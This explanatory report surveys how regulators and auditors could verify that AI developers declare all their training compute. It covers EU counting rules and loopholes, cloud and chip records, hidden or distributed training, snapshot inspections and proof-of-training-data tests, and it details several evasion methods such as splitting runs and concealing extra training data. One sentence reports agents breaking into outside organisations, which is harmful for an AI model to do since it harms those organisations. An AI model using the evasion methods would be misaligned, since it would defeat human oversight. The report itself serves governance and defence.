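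The documentation also stays with the company until the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, requests it. Under the transparency chapter of the Code of Practice, which the European Commission (2025) published to help companies comply, a request must state its purpose and cover only items strictly necessary for the Office's task at the time. These limits protect trade secrets but make it harder to search for missing runs, because an official who suspects an omission can rarely say in advance which item would reveal it.

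### What counts as training compute

A developer has to decide which compute to count when checking whether its model exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. Under the European Commission's (2025) guidelines, the general rule is to count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. The guidelines give examples of what to include and what to exclude. They are not legally binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

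| Work | Must the developer count it? |
|---|---|
| Pre-training and fine-tuning the model | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic data (training data that a model produces) | Yes, including data the developer then discards |
| Earlier training of weights that the developer merges into the model or starts from | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Evaluations and other purely diagnostic tests | No |
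| Research experiments that helped only by teaching the staff something | No |
| Failed experiments with synthetic data | No |
| Training a larger model from which the new model learns (distillation) | No |
| Training auxiliary models, such as those that score outputs during training | No |

Some of these distinctions are hard to apply to a real log. If a researcher generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts, but if the researcher discards all 100 as useless, none of it does. Two jobs with identical scheduler entries can therefore be counted differently, depending on what someone later did with the output.

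Distillation can remove much more compute from the total. Suppose a developer trains a model with 200 billion weights on 16.7 trillion tokens, which takes about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and never releases it. The developer uses this model to generate a trillion tokens of training data, which takes about two operations per weight per token, or 4 × 10²³ FLOP. Training a smaller model with 20 billion weights on 20 trillion tokens, including the generated ones, takes another 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Under the guidelines, the smaller model's training compute is about 2.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, well under the threshold, although the whole project used eight times as much. The larger model might need its own documentation if a regulator considered it essential to the product, but a developer could argue that it was only a research tool.

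The guidelines also allow a fairly large error. Developers may use any estimation method if, in their best judgement, the result is accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. A developer that reports 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP could therefore have used up to 1.04 × 10²⁵, which is over the threshold, and still be within the allowed error. The developer must document its method, assumptions and uncertainties, so an auditor who obtains that document can at least see where the estimate is uncertain.

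Developers can estimate compute from chip time or from the size of the model and its training data, and the choice affects what an auditor can find. Suppose a training job occupies 10,000 GPUs for 50 days, but the developer abandons eight days of work and restarts from an earlier checkpoint. An estimate from chip time covers all 50 days unless someone subtracts the eight. An estimate from the finished model's weights and tokens covers only the other 42. The guidelines do not mention abandoned branches, and a developer could reasonably say that this one contributed nothing to the model's capabilities. The eight days are 16% of the chip time, which is within the permitted error. An auditor who asks for both estimates can look for the missing days in the job log.

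According to the Commission's FAQ, a company that fine-tunes somebody else's model becomes a provider only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the original took 9 × 10²³ FLOP, a company that modifies it using 2.5 × 10²³ FLOP does not have to produce documentation as a provider, even though this is more than twice the compute at which the Commission would usually treat a newly trained model as general-purpose. A company that exceeds the one-third threshold has to document only its own changes and new data.

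### Loopholes and a stricter count

Before the Commission issued its guidelines, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, examined four ways to make a model more capable without a matching rise in its counted training compute. One was fine-tuning, because US rules at the time did not make clear whether it counted. They proposed counting fine-tuning once it exceeded 15% of the original compute. They reasoned that about 14.4% more compute lowers a language model's prediction error by 2%, roughly the smallest improvement that can be distinguished from random variation. They considered it impractical to count every smaller modification because the model-sharing site Hugging Face already listed more than 80,000 variants of Meta's Llama models.

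Model reuse, which includes distillation, can reduce the compute needed by up to about a factor of ten. Pistillo and Villalobos describe an "incognito" model that is trained above the threshold, never sold, and used only as a teacher for a smaller product. They note that whether this works depends heavily on how thoroughly regulators verify reports and whether they look for unreleased models. They proposed, among other remedies, regulating the smaller model whenever its teacher exceeded the threshold. The Commission instead left the teacher's training compute out of the smaller model's total.

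The third technique is model expansion, in which a developer adds untrained weights to a trained model and continues training. Estimates of the compute saved range from 20% to 76%. Under the Commission's rule on existing weights, the original training now counts, but the saving still lowers a capable model's compute total. The last technique uses more compute for each answer. Using 100 to 1,000 times the usual amount can substitute for about 100 times as much training compute, and none of it appears in the training total. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that these ratios are uncertain because they come from experiments that were not designed to measure them.

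*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, by Stephen Casper, Luke Bailey and Tim Schreier, sets out seven principles. The first is to count all the compute a developer uses to develop a model, including compute for teacher models and for branches the developer tried and dropped. The paper criticises guidelines from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, for leaving out discarded branches and counting only end-to-end training.

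They exempt open resources that a developer gets free from others, partly because nobody can reliably trace the compute behind them. But they suggest regulators might still count resources the developer itself released recently, for instance within six months before the project began. This would close a gap in the Commission's list that could let a developer generate a large synthetic dataset, publish it, and train on it without counting the compute that produced it.

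They would also exempt work done only to reduce risks to society. Exempt work would still be recorded, because they want developers to submit an itemised report that justifies each estimate and exemption. This may be the most useful of the seven principles for checking completeness, because an auditor can match each item with jobs in the compute log, which is impossible with a single total. They also propose separate thresholds for cost and compute. A developer that buys outputs from another company's model may not know how much compute was used to produce them, but it will have an invoice. It remains unclear how to treat basic research that later benefits several models.

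### Whether the AI Office looks for omissions

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate models, require changes and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives it as 29 August. Mätzler's firm represents AI providers before the regulator.

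One set of requests concerned security, outside evaluation of models and monitoring of their use. Another set went to more than 30 companies that had not published the training data summaries the Act requires. Nothing in Mondaq's account suggests that the Office asked for lists of runs or checked any company's compute figures. The Office can fine a company for an incomplete answer, which gives the company's lawyers a reason to search carefully, but the Office first has to learn that something is missing.

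The EU AI Office seems willing to look beyond what companies volunteer. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), a blog post relaying a Euronews report, describes requests to both companies after their agents broke into outside organisations. The Office had judged the documents they disclosed voluntarily insufficient. Lawyers disagree about whether the EU AI Act covers those incidents.

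Training-data summaries are easier to check than compute records because developers must publish them. *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) reported in March 2026 that OpenAI, Google and xAI had published none. Four of the five summaries it found, mostly from open-source developers, met the paper's standard. Companies show their compute documentation only to officials who ask for it, so the public cannot check even whether it exists.

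Checking the contents is even harder. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) argues that existing privacy and consumer-protection agencies probably cannot investigate misleading disclosures about training data because they lack expertise in AI. It recommends against requiring disclosures unless there is already a way to verify them or the law creates one. The AI Office has more relevant expertise, but it would still need data from outside the company to discover an unlisted run.

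### Rules in the United States

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. A developer has to estimate this total to know whether the law applies, but it does not have to report the figure or list its runs. The summaries of risk from internal use can cover models that the company never releases, so they go further than most European documentation, but they describe risks, not compute. The law's narrow record-keeping duty requires a company that redacts a published safety document to keep the full version for five years. The state can penalise false statements, but no agency receives records that it could check for a missing run.

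New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version that the legislature passed in 2025 would have required developers to record their safety tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. Later amendments brought the law closer to California's. Even the original requirement would have been more useful for checking whether records were accurate than whether they were complete. Laws that require outside audits might add a check, depending on what the auditors are allowed to see.

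The broadest American reporting rule was Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025. It required the Commerce Department to collect reports on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, whether or not the developer released them. It also covered planned training, and companies with very large computing clusters had to report the clusters' location and capacity. Officials could have roughly compared that capacity with the reported runs, which the European and state rules do not make possible. Smaller experiments were exempt. At the end of 2024, Pistillo and Villalobos knew of no model above the threshold, so the order had little chance to test this kind of reporting before it was revoked.

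### DeepSeek's training cost and OpenAI's experiments

Developers also publish figures voluntarily, and readers can easily overestimate what these cover. In its 2024 technical report on the V3 model, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that training took 2.788 million GPU-hours on Nvidia's H800 chips, or $5.576 million at an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour. DeepSeek stated that this covered only the official training and excluded earlier research and experiments on the model's architecture, algorithms and data. Much of the press coverage omitted that qualification and treated the sum as the cost of developing the model.

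An outsider can check whether the figure is plausible for the run it describes. V3 uses 37 billion weights for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the main training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. DeepSeek attributed 2.664 million of the GPU-hours to this stage, which implies about 3.4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second for each chip. That speed is ordinary for such hardware, so the figure is believable. However, this check can't show how many experiments DeepSeek ran beforehand.

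Casper and colleagues also call DeepSeek's accounting myopic because DeepSeek improved V3 by distillation from another of its models, R1, but the total does not include R1's training. They conclude that the real cost was much greater than $6 million, but could not say by how much without R1's costs.

The best-known estimate of the excluded part comes from the research group Epoch AI, which estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024. Epoch estimated that most of this went to experiments and other research, including work on unreleased models, rather than to the final training runs of released models. The split is approximate because Epoch combined press reports about OpenAI's spending with its own estimates of what each model cost to train. But even if final runs had taken 40%, documents that described every one of them perfectly would have left out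 $3 billion of compute. The proportion at DeepSeek may have been quite different.

### Published claims and unpublished tests

Published test results have a similar problem, because readers often cannot tell how a developer obtained them. In *From Claim to Check*, Chaudhury (2026) audited 61 claims about performance, safety and reliability from 16 public documents by 12 model creators, to see whether someone could validate each claim using only the information released with it. Using a six-field reproducibility rubric, Chaudhury found that only 21% of the claims, or about 13, were directly verifiable. The most common faults were ambiguous wording, incomplete descriptions of the test procedure, and missing access to the materials needed to evaluate the claim.

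Chaudhury presents this as a proof of concept, and 61 claims are a small sample. Even if they were randomly selected, the true share of verifiable claims could be from about 13% to 33%. A claim that fails the rubric may still be true. The result matters for completeness mainly because incomplete procedures can conceal how many times a developer ran a test before publishing a result.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* by Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) is a rare case in which outsiders found developers' unpublished tests. The researchers studied Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Developers could enter several private variants of a model before release and publish the score of only one. The researchers collected a sample of these comparisons over several months and prompted the anonymous models to identify their developers.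 They counted 27 private variants from Meta in the period before it released Llama 4.

Publishing only the best of many scores can inflate the published result substantially. With 27 equally good variants and normally distributed errors, the highest score will on average be about two standard deviations above the true value, or about 20 points if the standard deviation is ten points. New votes after the release should gradually remove this gain, but if the chosen variant really is better than the others, the developer will keep that advantage.

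LMArena, the organisation behind the site, disputed the paper, replying that it had published information about pre-release testing since March 2024 and that it made no sense to list scores for models the public could not use. That is a fair reason to keep those models off the main ranking, but the site could still have stated how many variants each developer had tried. The paper also has weaknesses. Its count is inexact because models sometimes give the wrong answer about who made them, and several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the same leaderboard.

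The researchers' method still tested completeness, because they started from activity on the site and looked for the matching public scores. They could do this only because Meta had tested its variants on a platform open to everyone. If the company had run the same 27 comparisons on its own chips with paid participants, the researchers would have had no contests to sample.

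## Records held by cloud providers and the search for undeclared hardware

Outsiders could count Meta's unpublished variants because Meta had tested them on another organization's website. An auditor has the same advantage when a developer rents chips from a cloud provider, because the provider keeps its own record of who used them. The developer cannot edit that record, and the provider has a commercial reason to keep it complete, since it cannot bill for GPU-hours it fails to record.

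Chip sellers and electricity suppliers also keep records of what they sold, and an auditor can learn something different from each.

| Who holds the record | What it can confirm | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud provider | Chips rented, hours of use, network traffic | What the job was for, and any work on chips rented elsewhere |
| Chip seller | Number and type of chips delivered, the buyer and the date | Where the chips are now, and whether anyone uses them |
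| Electricity supplier | Energy used by a site | How much of the energy went to AI chips, and which jobs they ran |

Suppose a provider's invoices for two weeks come to 4.2 million GPU-hours, but the developer's compute log shows only 3.9 million on that provider's chips. The other 0.3 million may be hours when the developer had chips reserved but left them idle. If the provider also measured how busy the chips were, the auditor can tell idle hours from unlisted runs.

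### What a cloud provider can see

In *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), Heim, Fist and colleagues proposed that cloud providers act as intermediaries between AI developers and regulators. They read providers' privacy policies and interviewed six commercial providers to find out what data the industry already had. Providers do not normally look at a customer's code or data, but they collect much other information.

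Every provider has billing data, including the type and number of chips and the hours of use. Heim and colleagues consider these data very difficult or impossible for a customer to falsify. Providers also monitor power and network traffic to keep their equipment working, and some measure how heavily each chip is used. A customer could distort these measurements by running a job in an unusual way, but the job would probably run less efficiently. Names, addresses and other identifying details are easier to fake.

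An auditor can calculate the most computation a customer could have run from billing data alone, without knowing anything about the jobs. A customer that rented 2,000 GPUs for 30 days had 1.44 million GPU-hours. Even if each GPU ran at a full theoretical speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second, the total would be about 5.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the customer cannot have trained a model above the EU threshold on those chips alone. Traffic in and out of the data centre can then help show whether machines elsewhere took part in the same run.

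Identifying which jobs were training is harder with such data. Researchers have classified AI workloads with about 95% accuracy, but mostly using jobs they ran themselves on a few kinds of hardware. Heim and colleagues warn that even a 5% error rate may be too high if a mistake means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

In early 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed rules under an executive order from President Biden that would have made American cloud providers verify their foreign customers' identities and report those customers' large training runs. Heim and colleagues wanted to extend this to domestic customers. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* describes a stricter version, in which a developer notifies a government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and the provider checks the notification before granting access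 to the chips. The Board adds that developers could avoid some checks by renting chips in another country.

Some of the largest developers are their own cloud providers. Google, for example, trains models in data centres it built itself, so its usage records are internal logs like any other developer's. Other developers have close financial ties to the companies that supply their chips. Heim and colleagues think both arrangements create unusually strong incentives to collude on false reports, and suggest inspections, whistleblower schemes and rules to keep providers independent of their customers. Until such rules exist, an auditor should probably give less weight to a provider's records if the provider also owns a large share of the developer.

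### Jobs split to stay below a threshold

A developer could avoid a reporting threshold by dividing a large run among several jobs, accounts or providers. This resembles structuring in banking, where a customer breaks a large payment into smaller ones that the bank doesn't have to report. Seferis and Fist (2026) argue in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* that cloud providers could detect divided runs mostly with data they already have.

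They assume that fewer than ten providers can host the training of a frontier model. They also assume that these providers verify their customers' identities, record the hardware, hours, energy and network traffic for each job, and report large jobs to each other or to a central body. They assume that a developer wants to finish training within about 18 months, because a model that took three years or more would be out of date.

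Seferis and Fist's method begins by comparing each job with three thresholds: total operations, operations per second, and the speed of the connections between machines. A job that exceeds all three counts as training, and a job that exceeds one or two counts as potential training. They set the threshold for total operations low so that the method still flags the parts of a run divided into smaller jobs. If the law requires developers to report runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, for example, they suggest a threshold of 10²⁴.

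The method then adds up each customer's suspicious jobs over every possible period. It combines jobs that follow one another, and jobs that run at the same time and exchange a lot of data. If the total exceeds the legal threshold, or the customer is computing fast enough to reach it within three or four years, the regulator inspects the customer. For example, six consecutive jobs of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP would each be below a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, but together they total 1.2 × 10²⁶.

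The speed limit would flag many honest customers. Reaching 10²⁶ FLOP in three years takes about 10¹⁸ operations per second, or roughly 2,600 GPUs at 4 × 10¹⁴ each. A company that used this many GPUs to answer customers' requests could therefore face an inspection without training anything. Seferis and Fist accept false alarms because few companies can afford frontier training. The method is best seen as a way to choose which customers to inspect, and someone still has to compare those customers' jobs with what they declared.

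Seferis and Fist tested the method only by reasoning through scenarios, not by running it on real or simulated jobs, so there is no measured detection rate. Some of their reasoning is fairly convincing. For example, a customer who adds fake activity to disguise a training job must still run the operations that training needs, so the total stays above the threshold.

The reasoning about parallel jobs is weaker. Seferis and Fist acknowledge that their method would fail if the parts of a run could train almost independently, with very little data passing between them, but they doubted that this would work for frontier models, partly because the experiments they cite used only four servers with eight GPUs each. Developers have since gone much further. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, describes Covenant-72B, a model of about 73 billion weights. The group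 that built it trained it over the internet and compressed the data passing between sites about 146-fold with negligible loss of quality.

The method also depends heavily on providers sharing their records. If a developer divides a run of 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP equally among four providers that do not compare records, each sees only 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The speed limit helps somewhat, since a provider may notice a customer computing suspiciously fast, but a small enough share would pass both tests. Seferis and Fist say that this sharing is only partly in place and that the main obstacles are political, because governments would have to agree on a common procedure. Heim and colleagues add that exchanging customers' data could raise antitrust problems.

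Heim and colleagues were less worried about developers splitting a training run across providers, because each generation of models has usually needed about ten times as much compute as the last. If a regulator sets the threshold just above the existing generation, a developer would need more than ten providers to keep every share of the next model below it, and few providers are large enough. But a developer could still split a run only slightly above the threshold between two providers.

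An auditor with access to the developer's financial accounts can find undisclosed cloud providers more simply by identifying payments to cloud companies and asking each company for its usage records. This works even if the providers don't share information with each other, but it will miss chips that an affiliate or business partner paid for.

### The precedent of nuclear inspections

Cloud providers know when someone is using the chips they rent out, but they will have no record of the use of chips that a developer buys and leaves out of its compute inventory. Nuclear inspectors have faced a similar problem. Before 1991, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) concentrated on checking the nuclear material that countries had declared. It inspected Iraq's regularly, but after the Gulf War inspectors discovered that Iraq had also been trying to enrich uranium at undeclared sites. *Artificial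 Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) lists four clandestine nuclear efforts uncovered since 1991, in Iraq, Iran, Syria and North Korea. In 1997 the IAEA approved a model agreement under which countries give inspectors more information and access to more places.

The main lesson of nuclear inspections, that checking declared sites does not reveal undeclared ones, also applies to chips, but some of the remedies carry over less well. Inspectors can find particles of enriched uranium on a surface long after the work has stopped, but a training run leaves nothing comparable in the building once someone removes the machines. AI chips are also ordinary commercial goods that companies buy by the million. But very few companies can make advanced AI chips, while many countries can mine uranium, so purchase records should be more useful for chips.

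### Purchase records and chip registries

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes how few companies the supply of advanced chips depends on. Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing chips. A verifier could therefore track new chips from a small number of factories.

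An auditor can use sellers' records to test a developer's compute inventory directly. Suppose the records show that a developer received 112,000 chips over three years. The developer has documents showing that it sold 4,000 and scrapped 3,000, and its inventory lists 100,000. The auditor should ask where the other 5,000 are.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), would use purchase records in this way to check that countries had reported all their chips. It argues that even a classified government programme has probably bought chips through traceable channels at some point. Baker and colleagues would also collect documents from suppliers of other data-centre equipment, because a data centre needs many specialised parts besides chips.

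Outsiders have already traced many chips from public information. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the research group Epoch AI linked 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips (about 78%) to the companies that own them. It attributed another 1.1 million to China without naming the owners. The remaining 3.4 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Epoch also searched separately for large data centres, and the sites it found held only 15% of the total.

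These estimates are useful for judging how many chips could be outside any inventory, but they are much too rough for auditing one company. The 5,000 missing chips in the example are about 0.025% of the world total. To find a gap of that size, an auditor needs delivery records for that company, preferably with serial numbers.

Proposals for a chip registry would require owners to report when they acquire, transfer or scrap a chip, so that every chip always has a named owner. An inspector could then pick serial numbers from the registry and ask to see the chips. The registry would have gaps for smuggled chips and chips sold before it began, and a developer could still rent chips from an owner abroad.

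A trusted server could also check a chip's location by sending it a coded message and timing the reply, which cannot travel faster than light. If the reply arrives after two milliseconds, the chip is at most 300 kilometres away. Rahman notes that existing chips lack this mechanism and that owners could add it only to chips with suitable firmware. Scher and Thiergart point out that anyone who extracted a chip's secret key could fake its replies.

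Scher and Thiergart think tracking chips is more reliable than searching for secret data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten give another reason to start with the supply chain. If every new chip goes from the factory to a monitored site, inspectors have to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement begins.

### Satellite images, electricity and inspections

That initial search would be difficult. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts, enough to power roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The most distinctive feature is the cooling equipment. Smaller data centres look more like ordinary buildings, and there are many more buildings to check. The 5,000 missing chips would need about five megawatts, so satellites might not find them even if they were all in one building.

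Electricity records can narrow the search. MIRI's draft treaty compares the 700 watts used by one H100 to the power use of an average American home. A large data centre therefore needs heavy power lines, which are visible from above. The draft also suggests inspecting aluminium smelters, which use about as much electricity as a large data centre, in case someone has secretly converted one.

Heim and colleagues mention an EU rule, made for other purposes, that requires operators to report energy use for data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment, or roughly 500 H100s by the same conversion. The operators write these reports themselves, but an auditor could compare them with electricity bills. The comparison would be less useful for finding hardware hidden inside a large declared site. An extra 5,000 chips among 100,000 would add about 5% to the bill, and an auditor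 without detailed power measurements could mistake that for the effect of a change in the weather or the workload.

Inspectors can check declared sites more easily than undeclared ones. Scher and Thiergart propose that inspectors count the chips at a declared site and install cameras to make sure none leave. Baker and colleagues also propose checking for hidden rooms. For undeclared sites, inspectors first need a reason to visit a particular building, such as an unexplained delivery or a tip from an employee.

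Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that as dangerous training needs less hardware, the search for hidden chips will fail before any other part of an international agreement. They reviewed eight proposals for such agreements and found that they focused more on monitoring known chips than on finding unknown ones.

### Training spread over many small sites

A developer could also try to avoid detection by using many sites, each too small to attract attention. MIRI's draft treaty would require owners to register any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s and would ban new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Rahman, who works at MIRI, built a simulator to estimate what a well-funded developer could train in about two years using only sites at or below the 16-H100 limit, linked by ordinary internet connections.

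The method works because each site can train its own copy of the model, or part of one, and exchange compressed updates with the others only occasionally. This saves network traffic but wastes compute, since the copies diverge between updates. Small sites also have too little memory for very large models, so the developer trains a small model on more data than is efficient. The last column of the table therefore gives the compute that would produce an equally good model in one well-designed data centre.

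| Target for training compute | Sites | Hardware cost | Equivalent compute in one data centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP, the draft treaty's limit | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 10²⁵ FLOP, the EU threshold | 34 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10²⁴ |
| 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, as for Meta's Llama 3.1-405B | 625 | $441 million | 1.2 × 10²⁵ |
| 10²⁶ FLOP, the California threshold | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |

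These results are simulated. Covenant-72B, the largest comparable run that Rahman found, used 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, less than half the smallest target in the table. Rahman based the main efficiency estimates on experiments with at most 16 copies of a model and extrapolated to as many as 250 times that number. The costs of the largest runs are therefore very uncertain, though Rahman considers it a robust finding that distributed training can cross the thresholds.

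*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of ways to enforce AI rules through chips, is more cautious about whether distributed training can keep up with the frontier. But it warns that if the method keeps improving, large training runs could become physically undetectable within a decade.

MIRI responded by adding a memory limit to its draft treaty, under which owners would also have to register any cluster with more high-speed memory than 16 H100s have. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) claims that the limit nearly doubles the cost of secret frontier-scale training, while Rahman's paper estimates an increase of about 50% for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP. Both papers say the developer would need about five times as many sites.

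MIRI concludes that a developer would be "highly unlikely" to keep such an operation secret. Under the treaty, countries would register most existing chips at the start, so few would be available for hidden sites. A large network would also need many technicians, any of whom could report it, and an inspection of one site might reveal the others.

This argument is much stronger for large runs than for small ones. MIRI's post refers to tens of thousands of sites, but the largest run in the table has fewer than 5,000 and the smallest has two. Suppose each person who knows about a secret run has a 1% chance per year of reporting it, and the run lasts two years. If 100 people know, the chance that at least one reports it is about 87%, but if only five know, it is about 10%. The 1% is only an illustration, and technicians may install machines without learning what they are for.

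How well a detection method works can also depend on who runs the operation. Rahman rates whistleblower programmes as highly effective against private groups but not very effective against governments. A chip registry with location checks rates high against private groups and medium against governments, while short-notice inspections rate medium against both. Monitoring internet traffic is almost useless against either, because the traffic is encrypted and each site needs less bandwidth than an average American household has. Cloud providers are better placed to notice suspicious traffic because they know which customer is using which machines.

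A private company would also have trouble hiding what it spent on chips. Distributed training uses compute less efficiently, so it needs more chips than the same run in one data centre. Rahman argues that private purchases worth hundreds of millions of dollars would be easy to detect in a market economy. This may be the best reason to expect that a company could not hide a frontier-scale run for long.

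MIRI's conclusion is therefore plausible for a private company attempting a very large run while the treaty is fully in force. It is less convincing for a government. It is weakest for runs just above the treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, because the two-site run in the table would use only 32 GPUs and already complies with the new memory limit. Without the treaty, an auditor would have no universal registry and no right to inspect suspicious buildings, and would have to rely mainly on records of the company's payments and its suppliers' deliveries.

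## Re-running, sampling and cryptographic proof of declared runs

Once an auditor knows which chips a developer has, they need to find out what each chip did. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposed a scheme that later researchers have built on. Chips would occasionally save evidence of the model they were working on, an inspector would examine a random sample of chips, and the developer would have to match each piece of evidence with a declared run. A completeness test should work this way, from the chip to the record. Most later methods start from a declared run and test whether the developer described it truthfully.

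### Snapshots from sampled chips

A large model has too many weights to fit on one chip, so developers divide it among many, and each chip's memory holds an up-to-date piece of the model. In Shavit's scheme, the chip's firmware (its built-in control software) would pause the chip at random moments and copy that piece to the developer's storage. If the developer knew the timing in advance, it could swap in other weights just before a copy was made. The firmware would also compute a hash of the copy and keep it on the chip or send it to a server that the inspector trusts. The developer could then keep the weights secret but could not later replace them undetected.

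The inspector checks the serial number of each selected chip, looks for signs of tampering, and reads the hashes. For every hash, the developer must supply a training transcript: the data, settings and checkpoints of the run that produced the hashed snapshot. Small runs need transcripts too, because an inspector can't tell from one piece of a model how large the run was. If the developer has no transcript for a snapshot, the inspector has probably found a run that is missing from the records.

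By the sampling formula, if 1% of chips served a hidden run and each of them reveals it when inspected, 299 randomly chosen chips give a 95% chance of finding at least one. But a chip may have worked on the run without saving a snapshot. Shavit treats snapshots as random events that occur f times a day on average, so a chip that spends t days on the run has a chance of 1 − e^(−ft) of holding at least one. If the run used a share g of the chips, the number of inspections needed for a detection probability p is

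s = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − g(1 − e^(−ft)))

Shavit's full equation also adjusts for runs that last longer than one inspection period. The table assumes Shavit's example rate of one snapshot per chip every ten days and a hidden run on 1% of the chips.

| Days each chip spent on the hidden run | Chance that the chip holds a snapshot | Chance that 299 inspections find one | Inspections for a 95% chance |
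|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 95% | 94% | 314 |
| 10 | 63% | 85% | 473 |
| 3 | 26% | 54% | 1,155 |
| 1 | 10% | 25% | 3,147 |

A developer could not exploit this by moving a run from chip to chip. Suppose the run needs 1% of the chips for 30 days, and the developer instead spreads it across 10% of the chips, using each for three days. Each chip is less likely to hold a snapshot, but ten times as many chips could hold one. About 2.6% of all chips would have evidence, compared with 0.95% if the run stayed on the same chips.

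For large runs, the number of inspections is manageable. Shavit calculates that for an owner of 100,000 H100s, about 770 inspections a year would give a 90% chance of catching a run of 10²⁵ FLOP. Catching a run of 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 60, but catching one the size of GPT-3, at 3 × 10²³ FLOP, would take about 24,000. The 90% chance applies only to runs of at least twice the legal limit, because a snapshot from before the run reached the limit is not evidence of a violation. Shavit estimates that about 232 inspectors, each checking 1,000 chips a year, could monitor ten million chips worldwide for runs of 10²⁵ FLOP. For comparison, the IAEA had 280 active inspectors in 2021.

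Inspections would usually miss small experiments. A run of 1,000 GPU-hours would leave about four snapshots among 100,000 chips, so 299 inspections would have about a 1% chance of finding any of them.

Shavit's scheme is a high-level design, and it needs hardware security features that many existing chips lack. It must also allow for chips that do other work, such as climate modelling. Shavit knew of no straightforward way for firmware to recognise a training job, so some chips would have to be exempt. If a developer with 100,000 chips could exempt 5% of them, it could train on 5,000 chips without leaving snapshots.

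### Proof of training data

A snapshot is useful only if the inspector can tell a true transcript from a false one. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) addresses the closely related problem of how a developer can convince a verifier that a particular dataset produced a particular model. The paper calls this problem "proof of training data".

The developer hands over the training data in the order it was used, the code and settings, the random seeds, and a series of checkpoints. The verifier recomputes only segments of the run, because a government that repeated every developer's runs in full would need as much compute as all the developers combined. To check a segment, the verifier loads one checkpoint, trains on the declared data, and compares the result with the next checkpoint. Some difference is normal, so the verifier divides it by the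 distance the weights moved during the segment. If the ratio is small enough, the segment passes.

Even recomputing a sample of segments takes a lot of compute. The main experiment trained GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights, on 8.8 billion tokens in a run divided into 18 segments. Recomputing three segments would use a sixth of the original compute and catch a single false segment only one time in six.

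Choi and colleagues therefore looked for a test that used less compute, so that a verifier could apply it to every segment. They found that a model briefly memorises its training data. It predicts text it has just trained on slightly better than similar text it has not trained on, and this advantage is largest at the next checkpoint and then fades. The verifier can measure the advantage at each checkpoint on a sample of the declared data, and check whether it peaks where the transcript implies it should. With a 1% sample, these tests used about 1.3% of the original training compute. The effect was clearer in larger models, although the largest in the main experiments had only a billion weights.

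A developer might also try to design a false dataset that leads to the same final model. To make this harder, Choi and colleagues derive the starting weights and the order of the data from a hash of the dataset. Changing a single character changes the entire order, so the false data would no longer lead to the right checkpoints.

| False account | Result of the tests |
|---|---|
| Joining checkpoints from two runs to hide the early part of the second | Caught: the weights jump, and the model shows no memory of the earlier declared data |
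| Inventing checkpoints by averaging two real ones | Caught: the memorisation peaks are missing |
| Claiming data that the developer did not use | Flagged even when only 5% of the data was missing, so that the verifier can recompute the segment |
| Concealing a large amount of extra data in one segment | Caught: the weights move unusually far |
| Concealing a modest amount of extra data in a few segments | Missed |
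| Making small changes to the weights, for example to insert a backdoor | Missed |

Concealed extra data matters most for completeness because it is training missing from the record. The memorisation test cannot find it because the verifier doesn't have the concealed data to test. In the experiments, the extra training became visible when the developer added 50% more of the same kind of text to a segment, or only 5% of a different kind. A developer might be able to hide this extra training by secretly using a lower learning rate, which makes the weights move less. Choi and colleagues did not test whether that would spoil the model.

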